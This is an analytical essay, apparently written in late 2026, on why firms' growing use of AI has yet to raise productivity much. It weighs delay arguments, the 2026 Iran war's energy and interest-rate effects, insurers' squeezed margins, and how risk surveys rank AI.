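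Data from other countries could help settle the question. Australia's output per hour grew by 2.2% a year between 1995 and 2004 but only 1.2% between 2005 and 2021, according to Syverson's (2022) slides for *The Productivity J-Curve*. Growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. The recent American rate is about the same as Australia's in the earlier period, when computers were raising productivity. Australia's figures end before chatbots, so they can't show AI's effect, but they provide a baseline. If using AI raises national productivity, growth should pick up in Australia and other countries where firms have adopted it, including those that build few data centres.

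### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

AI can speed up a country's growth before any firm uses it well. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, that spending, minus whatever the company imports, counts towards the country's output during construction, even if the building later stands half empty. The growth from using AI comes afterwards, when an insurer settles more claims or a designer finishes more drawings in the same hours.

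Building data centres can also raise output per hour, because they contain a lot of expensive equipment and employ few people. Total factor productivity would leave out much of that effect, but the recent American figures are for labour productivity, which combines growth from building data centres with growth from using AI.

Swiss Re's *A fragmenting world and an investment mega-cycle* (2026) estimates that AI investment recently added between 0.5 and 1 percentage points to American economic growth. Information-processing equipment, software, research and data centres accounted for close to 40% of growth in the first three quarters of 2025, although some of that spending had nothing to do with AI.

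Actuarial Post's *Global economy set to grow 2.8% in 2027* reports Swiss Re's forecast that AI will contribute about 0.4 percentage points of that growth. The contribution comes from investment in infrastructure, extra spending by people whose shares have risen, Asian technology exports, and "gradually broader enterprise adoption". Only the last is growth from using AI, so it is the only part that concerns the productivity gap.

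A rough calculation suggests that the use of AI accounts for less than half. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if AI investment adds 0.5 to 1 percentage points to American growth in 2027, as it did recently, it adds roughly 0.1 to 0.25 points to world growth. Swiss Re also expects rising household wealth to add 0.3 points to American growth, or a little under 0.1 points to the world's, and AI shares account for some of that. This leaves perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 points for Asian exports, investment elsewhere and the use of AI by firms worldwide. Exports of chips and other equipment probably account for much of that remainder.

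Growth from building can reverse even if AI remains just as useful. If technology companies cut their construction plans and share prices fall, most of the 0.4 points could disappear while insurers keep using their chatbots as before. A good year for world growth in 2027 would not mean that the firms buying AI had closed the gap.

### What would count against a delay

The delay argument can excuse almost any result. Its supporters can call a fall in productivity an investment, flat productivity the bottom of the curve, and a small rise the start of the payoff. A firm with no results after three years can always say it needs more time. Poor results today are consistent with both a late gain and no gain at all. The argument is useful only if its supporters say what they expect to see, and when.

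If gains from AI arrive late because firms must first reorganise, firms that reorganised early should pull ahead of similar firms that adopted AI later or left their processes alone. Researchers could test this by following both groups for several years, measuring output per hour and including firms that closed. If early reorganisers were no further ahead after four years than after one, that would be strong evidence against the delay argument. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would be less useful, because most adopters may not have reorganised anything.

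A delayed payoff also requires an earlier investment. The median firm in Baslandze and colleagues' study spent only about $2,000 on AI in 2025. Even if it spent another $11 on training and reorganisation for every $1 it spent on AI, which is about the highest ratio researchers have found for computers, the hidden investment would be $22,000, or 0.05% of the firm's revenue. That is far too little to cause a visible dip or recovery. Such a firm has hardly begun to invest, so its gains aren't late. The median firm expected to spend $35,000 in 2026, which at the same ratio could imply hidden investment of up to 0.8% of revenue, so a real dip could still come.

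Executives' own forecasts suggest when any delayed gains should appear. The 2026 results of the firms in Baslandze and colleagues' study should be available in early 2027 and will help show whether the revenue missing in 2025 was only late. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected a 1.4% gain over three years, by the winter of 2028–29. If a repeat survey found another 0.3%, that would be strong evidence against a delay of that length. Someone could still argue for a ten-year delay, but a firm can't plan around that, and few shareholders would wait that long.

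If AI's productivity gains are delayed, they should eventually spread from the industries that make AI to those that use it. Finance and professional services are good places to look, since they use AI heavily but build few data centres. If productivity there grew no faster than in industries that use little AI, even as daily use spread, the case for a delay would weaken. Faster growth would not prove the case, because the industries may differ in other ways, but it would be better evidence than a strong quarter for the whole economy.

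### Whether the surveys describe outdated models

Another defence of AI is that surveys describe the past while the models keep improving. METR, which also ran the trials with programmers, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

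At that pace, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year. Yotzov and colleagues' survey, which ended in January 2026, covered the previous three years. For most of that time, even the best models could not reliably do an hour's work on their own. The Danish data on pay and hours are older still. Neither study can show that today's models are of little benefit to firms, and neither should be used to predict that 2027 will look like 2024.

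Checking and bottlenecks still limit what a firm gains, so a tenfold longer time horizon doesn't mean ten times the output. A model that fails half the time on a 27-hour task is most useful where software can test the result, as it often can in programming.

METR's tasks also differ from much office work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a claimant is lying, or which clients a broker should pursue, may be closer to these tasks than to programming. The models could improve at such work, but METR's doubling time does not predict when they will.

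Like the argument about delay, the argument about outdated models can always be made, because surveys take months to run and publish. A fairer test is to compare successive surveys. If better models quickly bring gains to more users, each survey should find larger gains than the last, even if all of them describe outdated models. In McKinsey's surveys so far, the share of respondents reporting an effect on profit has stayed flat while the models have improved greatly, which doesn't support that idea.

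Rapid progress in AI may even lengthen the delay. The insurer that took ten handlers off claims for a year needed more than three years to make up the lost output. If a much better model made its new process obsolete after two years, it would have regained only six of the ten units it gave up. Some of the investment would keep its value, because clean data and experienced staff are useful with any model. But an insurer that expects much better models soon has a good reason to put off an expensive redesign, and while it waits, it will appear in surveys as a firm that uses AI and gains little from it.

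## How war, energy prices and interest rates shorten the time available

If a firm's gains from AI arrive late, as the J-curve predicts, it has to keep paying until they do. Rosanes's summary of the Marsh warning says geopolitics is "narrowing the window", presumably the time a firm has before shareholders, lenders or its own finance chief insist on a return. A war can delay the gains or make those people less willing to wait. Organisations in Gallagher's survey expected to need 28 months on average to see a return, and the Iran war began only weeks after the survey came out.

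### The energy shock of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran. Iran attacked ships and laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, and tanker traffic soon fell almost to zero. Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas passed through the strait. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, rose from $72 a barrel just before the attacks to a peak of $126 on 30 April. The price was back to $74 in late June, after Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum to end the war, but the truce collapsed on 8 July.

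Oil was near a five-month high on 20 October although plenty of crude was leaving the Gulf, according to The Irish Times' *Oil wavers near five-month high as traders weigh risk of Iran threats* (2026). By 30 October it was heading for a sharp monthly rise, Cabral (2026) reported in *Oil prices set for sharp monthly rise on Hormuz strikes*. Prices fell in November, then jumped again when five tankers struck mines within about two days. Brent closed at $95.43 on 2 December, according to AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026). That was about a third above its pre-war price and about a quarter below its peak.

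The oil shortage has eased more than the price. Pan (2026) reported in *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* that Gulf oil exports in November were above 80% of their pre-war level. Analysts at the bank ING expected a growing surplus in 2027 and thought much higher prices unlikely. Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026) describes Gulf shipping as largely recovered. Much of the remaining price increase is therefore a premium for the risk of further disruption.

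Energy prices feed into inflation with a delay. In mid-2026, EY's *Global Economic Outlook* (2026) expected the war to add about 1.7 percentage points to worldwide inflation, bringing it to 4.7% in the last quarter of the year. This forecast assumed that Brent would end the year at $88. In a worse scenario, with oil at $100, inflation would reach 5.4%. The early December price is between $88 and $100, so inflation is probably between 4.7% and 5.4%.

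Long-term interest rates have also risen. By mid-year the American government was paying more than 5% to borrow for 30 years, the highest rate since 2007. EY blamed heavy government borrowing, uncertainty about inflation and doubts about central banks, so the war is only part of the cause. It expected the Federal Reserve to hold its rate into 2027 and the European Central Bank to raise its rate. The asset manager BlackRock thinks the yield on ten-year American government bonds could stay above 5% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *BlackRock Sees U.S. Growth at About 2% in 2027* (2026).

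### Dearer electricity and computing

Data centres use a lot of electricity, but little of the world's electricity comes from oil. The war affects electricity prices mainly through natural gas, and mostly in countries that import it by ship. A data centre in Japan is more exposed than one in Texas, which can use American gas.

Even a large rise in electricity prices would add little to most firms' AI bills. The insurer's agent described earlier prepares a claim for $4 in token charges and leaves a gain of $2.67 after checking. If electricity makes up a tenth of the token price and the AI company passes on the whole increase, a 30% rise in electricity prices would raise the charge to $4.12 and cut the gain to $2.55. A chip shortage would do more damage. If it raised token prices by half, the charge would rise to $6 and the gain would fall to $0.67.

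AI itself causes some of these shortages. EY says investment in AI is creating bottlenecks and price pressure in energy, semiconductors and data centres. Economists surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) expected new data centres to raise utility costs. These pressures would exist without the war, so a ceasefire would not end them.

### Squeezed budgets

Higher energy prices can do more harm by using up money that a firm would have spent on AI. The firm in the earlier profit example has revenue of 100, operating profit of 10 and AI costs of 0.4. If it spends 5 on energy and transport and those prices rise by 30%, its costs rise by 1.5 and its profit falls to 8.5. Cancelling all its AI spending would recover only about a quarter of the lost profit.

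In a bad year, a finance chief might cancel AI spending even if it is making the firm money. The firm can't stop heating its buildings, and it can usually see what it would lose by sacking a salesperson. But few firms can show what AI earns them, so a manager who wants to defend the AI budget has little evidence to offer.

Budgets tighten less at firms that can raise their own prices. Stuart James, who works with Marsh's multinational clients, said in the Marsh podcast *Tackling geopolitical risks in an era of higher friction* that inflation had squeezed everyone but some companies were very good at passing their costs on.

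Finance chiefs seem to have become more focused on the short term. McKinsey's *CFOs have been concerned about geopolitical impacts for months* reports that 28% of them chose long-term planning and resource allocation as a top priority, compared with half in a survey earlier in 2025. They were also spending less time on transforming their organisations, the work that AI seems to need most. But they had become more optimistic about growth and investment, so tight budgets probably don't explain the change. It also seems to have begun before the war.

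There is little direct evidence that firms have cut their AI budgets. When McKinsey ran its 2026 AI survey in May and June, oil had only just come down from its peak, and most respondents still expected their organisation to invest more in AI. The Census Bureau's measure of AI use by American businesses also kept rising through the war. Firms may have bought more AI software while cutting the training and redesign that go with it, but neither survey would show that.

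### Borrowing costs and the price of waiting

Higher interest rates reduce the value today of gains that arrive later. A firm compares the two by means of a discount rate, the yearly rate at which it marks down future gains when it compares them with money spent today. It usually sets this rate at what its lenders and shareholders expect to earn, with something added for risk. If the rate is *r*, a gain received in year *t* is worth

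value today = gain / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Suppose a firm spends $10 million now to redesign its work around AI and gains $4 million a year in years 2 to 5. At a discount rate of 10%, the gain in year 2 is worth $3.3 million today and the gain in year 5 is worth $2.5 million. Together, the four gains are worth $11.5 million today, so the project is worth $1.5 million after its cost. The table also shows the result at 5% and what happens if the gains start two years later.

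| Discount rate | Gains in years 2 to 5 | Gains in years 4 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.5 million | $2.3 million |
| 10% | $1.5 million | −$0.5 million |

At either rate the firm receives $16 million in total for its $10 million, but at 10% the late version isn't worth starting. The project breaks even at a discount rate of nearly 15% with gains in years 2 to 5, but at about 9% with the delay, so a firm with a late project has much less room for rates to rise.

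Market interest rates rose by far less than five percentage points in 2026. A more realistic increase in the discount rate, from 9% to 10%, would reduce the value of the original project by only about $0.4 million, while a two-year delay at 10% reduces it by $2 million. Most good projects will survive if the war makes borrowing slightly more expensive. The war becomes much more dangerous to them if it also makes managers postpone the redesign or distracts the people responsible for it.

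The discount rate can rise faster than market rates if investors think a project has become riskier. *Cambridge Risk Symposium* (Coppock, 2026), a set of Marsh slides from June, gives S&P Global's calculations for projects in three countries, with and without political risk insurance. In Ghana, the insurance lowered the extra return that investors demanded from 6.3% to 2.2%, which turned a losing project into a profitable one. In Indonesia, a reduction of less than one point raised the project's value by more than a third. Marsh sells this insurance, so it had reason to pick favourable cases. By the same arithmetic, a war that adds four points to the risk premium could make a sound project unprofitable, though few AI projects in rich countries face an increase that large.

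Inflation partly offsets higher interest rates, because as wages rise, each hour of work that AI saves is worth more. Suppose the $4 million is in today's wages and pay rises by 3% a year. The late version at 10% is then worth about $1.2 million instead of losing $0.5 million. A firm that raises its discount rate because of inflation but leaves its forecast of savings unchanged will reject projects that would have made money.

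Discounting also matters much less to firms that only subscribe to AI tools. A chatbot licence costs money each month and can bring benefits in the same month, so a firm can stop paying if it gets nothing. The typical firm in the study by Baslandze and colleagues spends so little on AI that it would hardly notice a higher interest rate. Firms that redesign work, as Mercer and others recommend, are the most exposed because redesign costs a lot at the start.

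Lenders and investors may favour companies that build AI over those that use it. EY says higher discount rates can crowd out private investment, but AI-related sectors have been relatively insensitive to them so far. It warns that capital could become concentrated in a few favoured themes while other investment stagnates. An insurer or hospital that wants to redesign its work may then pay more for capital than a company building data centres, even though that company will need customers like these. BlackRock favours companies that can turn AI investment into revenue, productivity and earnings. If other shareholders do the same, a firm that is still reorganising may struggle to persuade them to wait.

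### Access to chips and models

Governments can also delay AI projects directly. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. EY says export controls and industrial policy are raising operating costs and moving supply chains closer to home, particularly in semiconductors, energy and critical minerals. Christopher Coppock, who leads Marsh's geopolitical analysis, said in the podcast that governments would keep using export licences and blacklists of foreign firms. Governments also want to know who owns data centres and who can see the data in them. *Marsh Warns of Decision Paralysis Amid Geopolitical Shift* reports that the number of countries that screen foreign investment has more than doubled since 2015.

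Most firms rent computing power or pay to use a model over the internet rather than buying AI chips, so for them such controls would mean higher prices, longer waits, or a service that isn't available in one of their markets. A multinational insurer might have to use one model in Shanghai and another in Singapore, and test, connect and supervise both. If this raised the cost of the $10 million project to $12 million, the project would lose $0.5 million at a discount rate of 10%, the same loss as if its gains had come two years late.

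A firm can reduce the risk of losing access to an AI model by designing its systems so that it can replace the model, or by running a model on its own computers. Both add work at the start, which the risk may not justify for a firm that operates only in the United States. In China, or in a country that depends on foreign cloud services, restricted access could easily matter more than the price of oil.

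### What Marsh said about planning

Marsh's *Political Risk Report 2026* deals with a similar problem, the time managers have for long-term decisions. Captive International's *Marsh* (2026) covered its publication on 26 February, two days before the war. Marsh warns on the report's web page, *Political risk report 2026* (2026), that it finished the report before the escalation in the Middle East. The report therefore can't show how the war affected firms, only what Marsh thought of their planning beforehand.

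Marsh found that leaders broadly expect the global order to change by 2035 but that many spend most of their planning time on near-term volatility. In the podcast, Coppock cited a World Economic Forum survey in which 94% of executives and officials expected a different political order within ten years. His colleague Angela Duca cited an Oliver Wyman survey in which 89% of chief executives linked to the New York Stock Exchange, and 74% of Europeans, regarded geopolitics as a short-term risk. A chief executive can expect a different world in 2035 and still worry most about next month's tariffs, so these answers are less contradictory than Marsh suggests.

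Marsh had some reason to worry about the long term. More than 80% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, said uncertainty affected their results in 2025. American tariffs that year were the highest since the 1930s. Marsh also worried that heavily indebted governments might press central banks to keep debt affordable instead of controlling inflation, and that this pressure could raise borrowing costs for businesses.

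Marsh advised firms to form a view of how the world may change and use it in five- and ten-year plans. This is in tension with the November warning. Firms that think too much about the short term are partly responsible for their short window and should give AI projects more time, but concentrating on quick results is sensible for firms that war and interest rates have left with less time. A company with plenty of cash that cancels a five-year redesign because of one oil shock is probably making a mistake, while a company that has to refinance its debt next spring may have no choice.

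The report also recommended products that Marsh arranges. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Organizations risk decision paralysis amid global geopolitical shifts* (2026) reproduces a press release in which Marsh says credit insurance, political risk insurance and surety guarantees can help stabilise cash flow. That is reasonable advice for a mining company with a project abroad, but none of these products covers a company whose staff get little use from AI tools.

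### Why insurers have less room

In the Asia-Pacific article, Rosanes links insurers' narrower options to energy prices. The focus on that region makes sense because about 84% of the crude oil that passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2024 went to Asia.

Insurers use little energy, so higher energy prices affect them mostly through claims. When oil prices rise, transport, plastics, building materials and car parts also become more expensive, and insurers have to pay the higher repair costs on policies they priced before the increase. They can normally raise premiums when customers renew, but in a soft market they risk losing those customers to rivals that don't.

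Insurance prices were already falling before the war. Marsh (2026) reported that in the last quarter of 2025 rates fell by 5% in Asia and 12% in the Pacific, while American rates were flat. Libatique, in *APAC insurers confront geopolitics, catastrophes, and AI in 2026*, reported forecasts of slower premium growth across Asia-Pacific. In November 2025, Swiss Re forecast that premium growth would slow from 3.8% to 1.7% in 2026, with inflation eroding premiums and the reserves insurers hold for future claims (Insurance Times).

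This can quickly reduce an insurer's margin. Suppose for every $100 of premiums an insurer pays $65 in claims and $27 in expenses, and keeps $8. If its prices fall by 5% and the cost of claims rises by 3%, it receives $95, pays $67 in claims and still pays $27 in expenses, and keeps about $1. If AI then cut all its expenses by 5%, which would be a very good result, the insurer would recover $1.35 of the roughly $7 it had lost.

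The soft market can also hide savings from AI. Insurers and their investors watch the expense ratio, which is expenses divided by premiums. In the example, the ratio starts at 27%. When prices fall by 5%, it rises to 28.4% even though the insurer spends no more than before. If AI then cuts expenses by 5%, the ratio returns to 27%, and an investor comparing the two years would conclude that AI had done nothing. This may explain part of the limited effect on earnings reported in the Asia-Pacific article. An insurer could avoid the confusion by also tracking its cost per policy or per claim.

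Insurers' record with earlier technology isn't encouraging. They bought a great deal of software over the past decade, but Bain's *Insurance Industry Outlook* reports that expense ratios fell by only one percentage point while premiums doubled. The ratio includes sales commissions, which software doesn't necessarily reduce, and Bain has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells consulting to insurers.

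Forecasts for the whole industry are much milder than the example. Marsh Re collected analysts' estimates of the combined ratio, which is claims and expenses as a share of premiums. The ratio for global insurers was 90.3% in 2025, and analysts expect it to be 91.7% in 2027. The margin on $100 of premiums would fall from $9.70 to $8.30. To offset that by cutting expenses alone, insurers would have to save more in two years than Bain found they had saved in ten. Even without those savings, they would remain comfortably profitable.

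Reinsurers are under even less pressure. Analysts expect them to earn a return of 15.5% on shareholders' money in 2027, down from 18.9% in 2025 but far above the 9.2% that Marsh Re estimates shareholders require. The soft reinsurance market also makes protection cheaper for insurers. When interest rates rise, both insurers and reinsurers earn more on the premiums they invest until claims fall due, although the bonds they already own lose value.

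Claims from the war itself are also small for the industry as a whole. Verisk Maplecroft's *Beyond the storm* cites an estimate that political violence claims are approaching $2 billion, well above the $750 million from the war in Ukraine. By comparison, Marsh Re puts large insured catastrophe losses at $41 billion in the first half of 2026. Specialist insurers of ships and property in the Gulf may suffer badly, but storms are a greater threat to an insurer of Australian houses.

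Lisay reports that West Monroe and SAS called on insurers to show returns on AI in 2027 and warned that strategies aimed only at cutting costs will fail as falling rates squeeze margins. Both companies sell to insurers, but the example gives their argument some support. Expenses are $27 and claims are $65, so saving 2% of claims is worth $1.30, while saving 2% of expenses is worth $0.54.

AI might reduce claims by detecting fraud, settling cases before they reach court, or warning a factory about a faulty boiler. Deloitte's *Insurance industry outlook* expects property and casualty insurers to gain in 2027 from smarter selection and prevention of risks. Prevention makes everyone better off, but better selection can send bad drivers to a rival, which raises one insurer's margin at the other's expense. Both take longer to prove than a cut in office costs, because an insurer may not know for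 years whether the policies it sold in 2027 were good ones. An insurer that pursues these gains may therefore find it harder to show a return within the year.

### Why the pressure may matter less, or even help

Most forecasters expected growth to continue in 2027 despite the shocks of 2026. EY forecast that world growth would recover from 2.9% to 3.2%. Oxford Economics' *2027 economic outlook* (2026), published in September, forecast growth of between 2.8% and 3.0% for 2027, even though the firm expected traffic through the Strait of Hormuz to stay below normal until at least the end of that year. The firm has long argued that people overstate how much geopolitical shocks affect economic activity. The chief economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum also had a steadier outlook in September than in May, and AI was their leading source of optimism.

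Oxford Economics had lowered its forecasts for 2027 and saw a growing risk that stress in the oil market, or a disorderly end to the AI boom, would stop the expansion. World growth is also an average, so a firm with expensive debt can run out of time even in a good year. But if sales hold up, most firms will be able to pay for the AI projects they believe in, and those that run out of time will mainly be the ones that were already short of money.

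Cost pressure can also push firms to adopt AI faster. When wages and other costs rise, each hour of work saved is worth more. Employees may also accept changes in a crisis that they would otherwise resist. Marsh raised its own savings target in October 2026, in the eighth month after the war began, while it was using AI to reshape its back office.

Pressure favours projects that pay quickly over those that pay most. Suppose the firm with the $10 million redesign could instead spend $2 million on ready-made tools that save $1.5 million in each of the next two years. At a discount rate of 10%, the tools are worth a net $0.6 million, less than half as much as the redesign. If nervous shareholders make the firm demand 15%, the tools are still worth $0.4 million, but the redesign's net value falls slightly below zero. The firm therefore buys the tools and puts off the redesign. Its use of AI rises,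 and so does its profit for two years, but it gives up the larger gain the redesign would have brought later.

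## Whether the gap deserves first place among business risks

A firm that delays redesigning its work may miss a gain, but its accounts never record the loss. Most people would hesitate to call that a risk in the same sense as a fire. Marsh's reported ranking puts both on one list, which raises the questions of what kind of risk a poor return on AI is and how anyone could tell whether it is the largest.

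### Insurable losses and strategic risks

Insurance works best for accidents that cause a measurable loss. Suppose a firm owns a $10 million warehouse with a one in 500 chance of burning down in a given year, which makes its average yearly loss $20,000. An insurer that covers 10,000 such warehouses in different places can expect about 20 fires a year, so it can charge each owner somewhat more than $20,000 and be fairly sure of covering the claims. It can also establish when each fire happened and how much the repairs cost.

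A $10 million AI project that earns nothing is much harder to insure. It fails gradually, and the firm and its insurer could argue for years over whether the software or the management was to blame. A manager with insurance would also have less reason to make the project work. If four in ten $10 million projects fail, the premium for each would have to exceed $4 million. Many projects could also fail together, because firms rely on the same few models.

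The failed project is an example of strategic risk, in which a firm loses money through its own investments or its failure to invest. In *Countering the biggest risk of all*, Slywotzky and Drzik (2005) told managers that they had insured against many risks but not against the greatest, the strategic ones. *Countering strategic risk with pattern thinking*, in Mercer Management Journal, adds that managers and shareholders must bear this risk themselves. Slywotzky was a director at Mercer. Marsh's group, which includes Mercer, was therefore telling clients that their insurance did not cover their biggest risk long before it sold advice on AI.

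Kaplan and Mikes (2012), in *Managing Risks*, separate strategy risks from preventable ones, such as a rogue trader, and from external ones, such as a natural disaster. They call strategy risks "not inherently undesirable", because a firm accepts them in the hope of a higher return. AI projects carry this kind of risk, so although a firm wants as few fires as possible, it is probably attempting very little if none of its AI projects fail.

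The AI productivity gap already exists, so the risk is how much it might cost. It may cost a firm little if the firm planned for a long wait, but a great deal if it promised its lenders savings by June.

### Spending too much and holding back

A firm can err with AI by spending on projects that never pay off or by holding back while its rivals gain. Both errors are on Slywotzky and Drzik's list of seven strategic risks, which the NC State ERM Initiative's *Expanding ERM to Embrace Strategic Risk* summarises. The first is new-project failure, and the second resembles what they call a technology shift, as when digital cameras made film processing obsolete.

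Kaplan and Mikes warn that people often respond to bad results by putting more money into the same plan. Kelly reported a continued appetite for AI spending despite rising costs and sluggish revenue gains. This could be the same habit, or a reasonable bet that models will improve.

One defence is to set aside a reserve at the start. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA, Kaplan and Mikes found that a review board set reserves of 10% to 20% for a simple extension of an earlier mission and 50% to 75% for an entirely new component. The $10 million redesign discussed earlier had gains worth $11.5 million at a discount rate of 10%, so it would lose $0.5 million if it used up a 20% reserve. That is the top of the board's range for a simple extension, and few firms that redesign work around AI can say they are simply extending something they have done before.

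The gap between a firm's use of AI and its gain from it doesn't measure the risk of using too little. A firm that uses no AI has no gap, and a firm with a large gap could close it by cancelling its licences, even though that would be the wrong decision if AI is about to pay off.

How much a firm should fear each error depends on what it would cost. If *p* is the chance that AI eventually pays, *H* is the cost of having held back if it does, and *C* is the money wasted if it doesn't, spending is the better choice when

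*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose *C* is $10 million. If the firm would lose $30 million in business by holding back, it should spend as long as the chance of success is above 25%. If it would lose only $5 million, the chance has to be above 67%.

A gap is weak evidence about *p*, because firms would see poor early returns whether AI was going to pay off late or never. Suppose a firm thinks the two equally likely. If AI is going to pay off late, perhaps 85% of firms would see no clear profit this year, and if it never will, perhaps 95% would. A firm that sees no clear profit should then lower its estimate of the probability that AI will pay off from 50% to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.95), or 47%. O'Hanlon reports that the broker McGill gained more from its second attempt than its first, which is one reason not to treat an early disappointment as a failure. If a rival started to undercut the firm's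 prices, that would be much stronger evidence than the firm's own accounts.

### What other rankings put first

The best-known ranking is the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which surveyed 1,302 people from business, government, universities and civil society in August and September 2025. Geoeconomic confrontation came first, chosen by 18%. The term covers governments' use of tariffs, sanctions, investment limits and supply chains as weapons. Armed conflict between states came second with 14%, followed by extreme weather with 8%. Harm from AI came eighth with 4%.

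In October and November 2025, the German insurer Allianz (2026) asked 3,338 risk specialists in 97 countries to name up to three risks each. The respondents included its own customers, brokers, underwriters and claims experts. Cyber incidents came first, with 42%. AI rose from tenth place to second, with 32%, and business interruption was third, with 29%.

Kennedys' *AI tops global risk index for insurance sector in 2025* reports a survey in which 170 of the law firm's partners ranked AI adoption as the top risk, ahead of cyberattacks and extreme weather. Lawyers see what goes wrong when clients use AI, but they probably hear less about AI that works but makes no money.

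| Ranking | Who answered | First place | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, for 2026 | 1,302 leaders and experts | Geoeconomic confrontation | 8th |
| Allianz, for 2026 | 3,338 risk specialists | Cyber incidents | 2nd |
| Kennedys, for 2025 | 170 law-firm partners | AI adoption | 1st |

AM Best, a credit-rating agency for insurers, chose its three forces without a poll. *AM Best identifies three forces shaping insurance in 2027* (Hughes, 2026) reported in November that AM Best's Greg Carter thought cyberattacks like the recent ones on European supermarkets could shape insurers' fortunes. *Insurance Post*, which published the article, also files it under natural catastrophes, politics and AI. Swiss Re had named AI adoption, cyberattacks and natural catastrophes as its three forces in May, according to *Swiss Re maps London Market's AI, cyber and nat-cat outlook* (Araullo,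 2026).

These lists are weaker evidence against Marsh than they appear. The Forum defines a global risk as something that could harm a significant share of the world's output, people or natural resources, so one firm's wasted spending on software could not qualify. Allianz's AI category is broad enough to include part of the gap. Its chief economist, Ludovic Subran, expects firms that scale up AI to face unreliable systems, poor data, difficult integration and a shortage of skilled staff, all of which also explain why firms earn little from AI. Some of the 32% may have had much the same concern as Marsh.

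Marsh emphasized other risks in January. It sits on the advisory board for the Forum's report, and one of its presidents, Andrew George, commented on the results in Marsh's *Global business challenged by rapid emergence of a new age of competition* (2026). George mentioned divided societies, jobs lost to automation and failures of critical infrastructure, but no productivity gap. However, Marsh was responding to the Forum's list, and it could have changed its mind by November.

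### Why a ranking differs from an estimate of loss

The World Economic Forum ranked risks for 2026 by asking each person to pick, from a list of 33, the one most likely to cause a global crisis that year, and then counting the picks. A risk that everybody considered the second most likely would therefore have scored zero.

The same survey also asked respondents to rate the severity of each risk from one to seven. Harm from AI ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten. AI ranks 5th, 8th or 30th in this one survey, depending on the question and the period. In a separate survey for the report, more than 11,000 business leaders instead chose five threats to their country.

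Experts can also agree on the wrong risks. The 2020 edition of the *Global Risks Report* appeared weeks before Covid-19 spread around the world, but according to Wikipedia's article on the report, it did not rank pandemics among the top risks. This doesn't discredit the method, since a sensible ranking will often put unlikely disasters low, but it shows that a low-ranked risk can still happen soon after.

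Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by its cost. This example uses the earlier firm, with revenue of 100, operating profit of 10 and AI costs of 0.4, and assumes that each unit of lost sales reduces profit by half a unit. The probabilities below are guesses.

| Event in 2027 | Probability | Loss of profit | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI brings no benefit all year | 60% | 0.4 | 0.24 |
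| A cyberattack stops sales for two weeks | 5% | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| A rival with better AI takes 5% of sales | 5% | 2.5 | 0.13 |

Useless AI has the highest expected loss of the three risks, although it would do the least damage if it happened. A firm with little cash should care more about the two larger losses, because either could bankrupt it even though their expected losses are lower. If the probability of losing customers to a rival were 20%, that risk would have an expected loss of 0.5 and would rank first. The ranking therefore depends heavily on that probability, which none of these surveys estimated.

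Marsh has no known estimate of the risk's probability or potential loss. Rosanes's headline and summary give neither figure, and *People Risk 2026* was a survey of opinions. Without such an estimate, "defining" is best understood as a judgement about importance.

### Cyberattacks and liability for AI agents

Among the risks that AI creates or worsens, cyberattacks are the gap's strongest rival for first place. Michael Bruch, who heads risk consulting at Allianz, says AI is "supercharging threats" while firms increasingly rely on outside companies for critical data and services. AI helps attackers find weaknesses, and a firm's own AI tools give them more to attack. Allianz ran its survey in late 2025, before AI models became much better at hacking in 2026, so a new survey might well put cyberattacks even further ahead.

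A firm can avoid wasting money on AI by not buying any, but it is still exposed to attackers who use it. A cyberattack can also stop a retailer's sales within hours. However, firms can insure against part of the damage, and Bruch says large companies' spending on security has been paying off. Allianz has a financial interest in the subject because it sells cyber insurance, but the Forum's respondents, most of whom presumably don't, still ranked cyber insecurity sixth for severity over two years.

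Liability for what AI agents do is harder to judge. Subran lists automated decisions, discriminatory models, misuse of intellectual property, and uncertainty over who is responsible when AI output causes harm. An agent can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. The insurer with 100 claims handlers gained $90,000 a year from AI before passing any of it on to customers. If an agent wrongly refused 50 claims and each cost $5,000 in compensation and legal fees, the insurer would lose $250,000, or nearly three years of that gain.

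Efforts to close the productivity gap could increase this liability. If Marsh's warning leads managers to put showing a return by the end of 2027 above everything else, some will probably cut checks on agents' work first.

### The fall in AI share prices

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Nasdaq had not recovered by 4 December, when it was slightly below its level a month earlier, according to Xinhua.

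Share prices depend on the productivity gap because AI companies need customers who find AI worth paying for. Mercer expected AI-driven investment in the United States to approach $500 billion in 2026. If that money buys equipment that lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, the equipment has to earn about $130 billion a year after electricity and staff costs. After five years of investment at that pace, the equipment would have to earn about $660 billion a year. Consumers and advertisers can supply some of that, but much of it will have to come from businesses, which won't keep paying for tools that earn them nothing.

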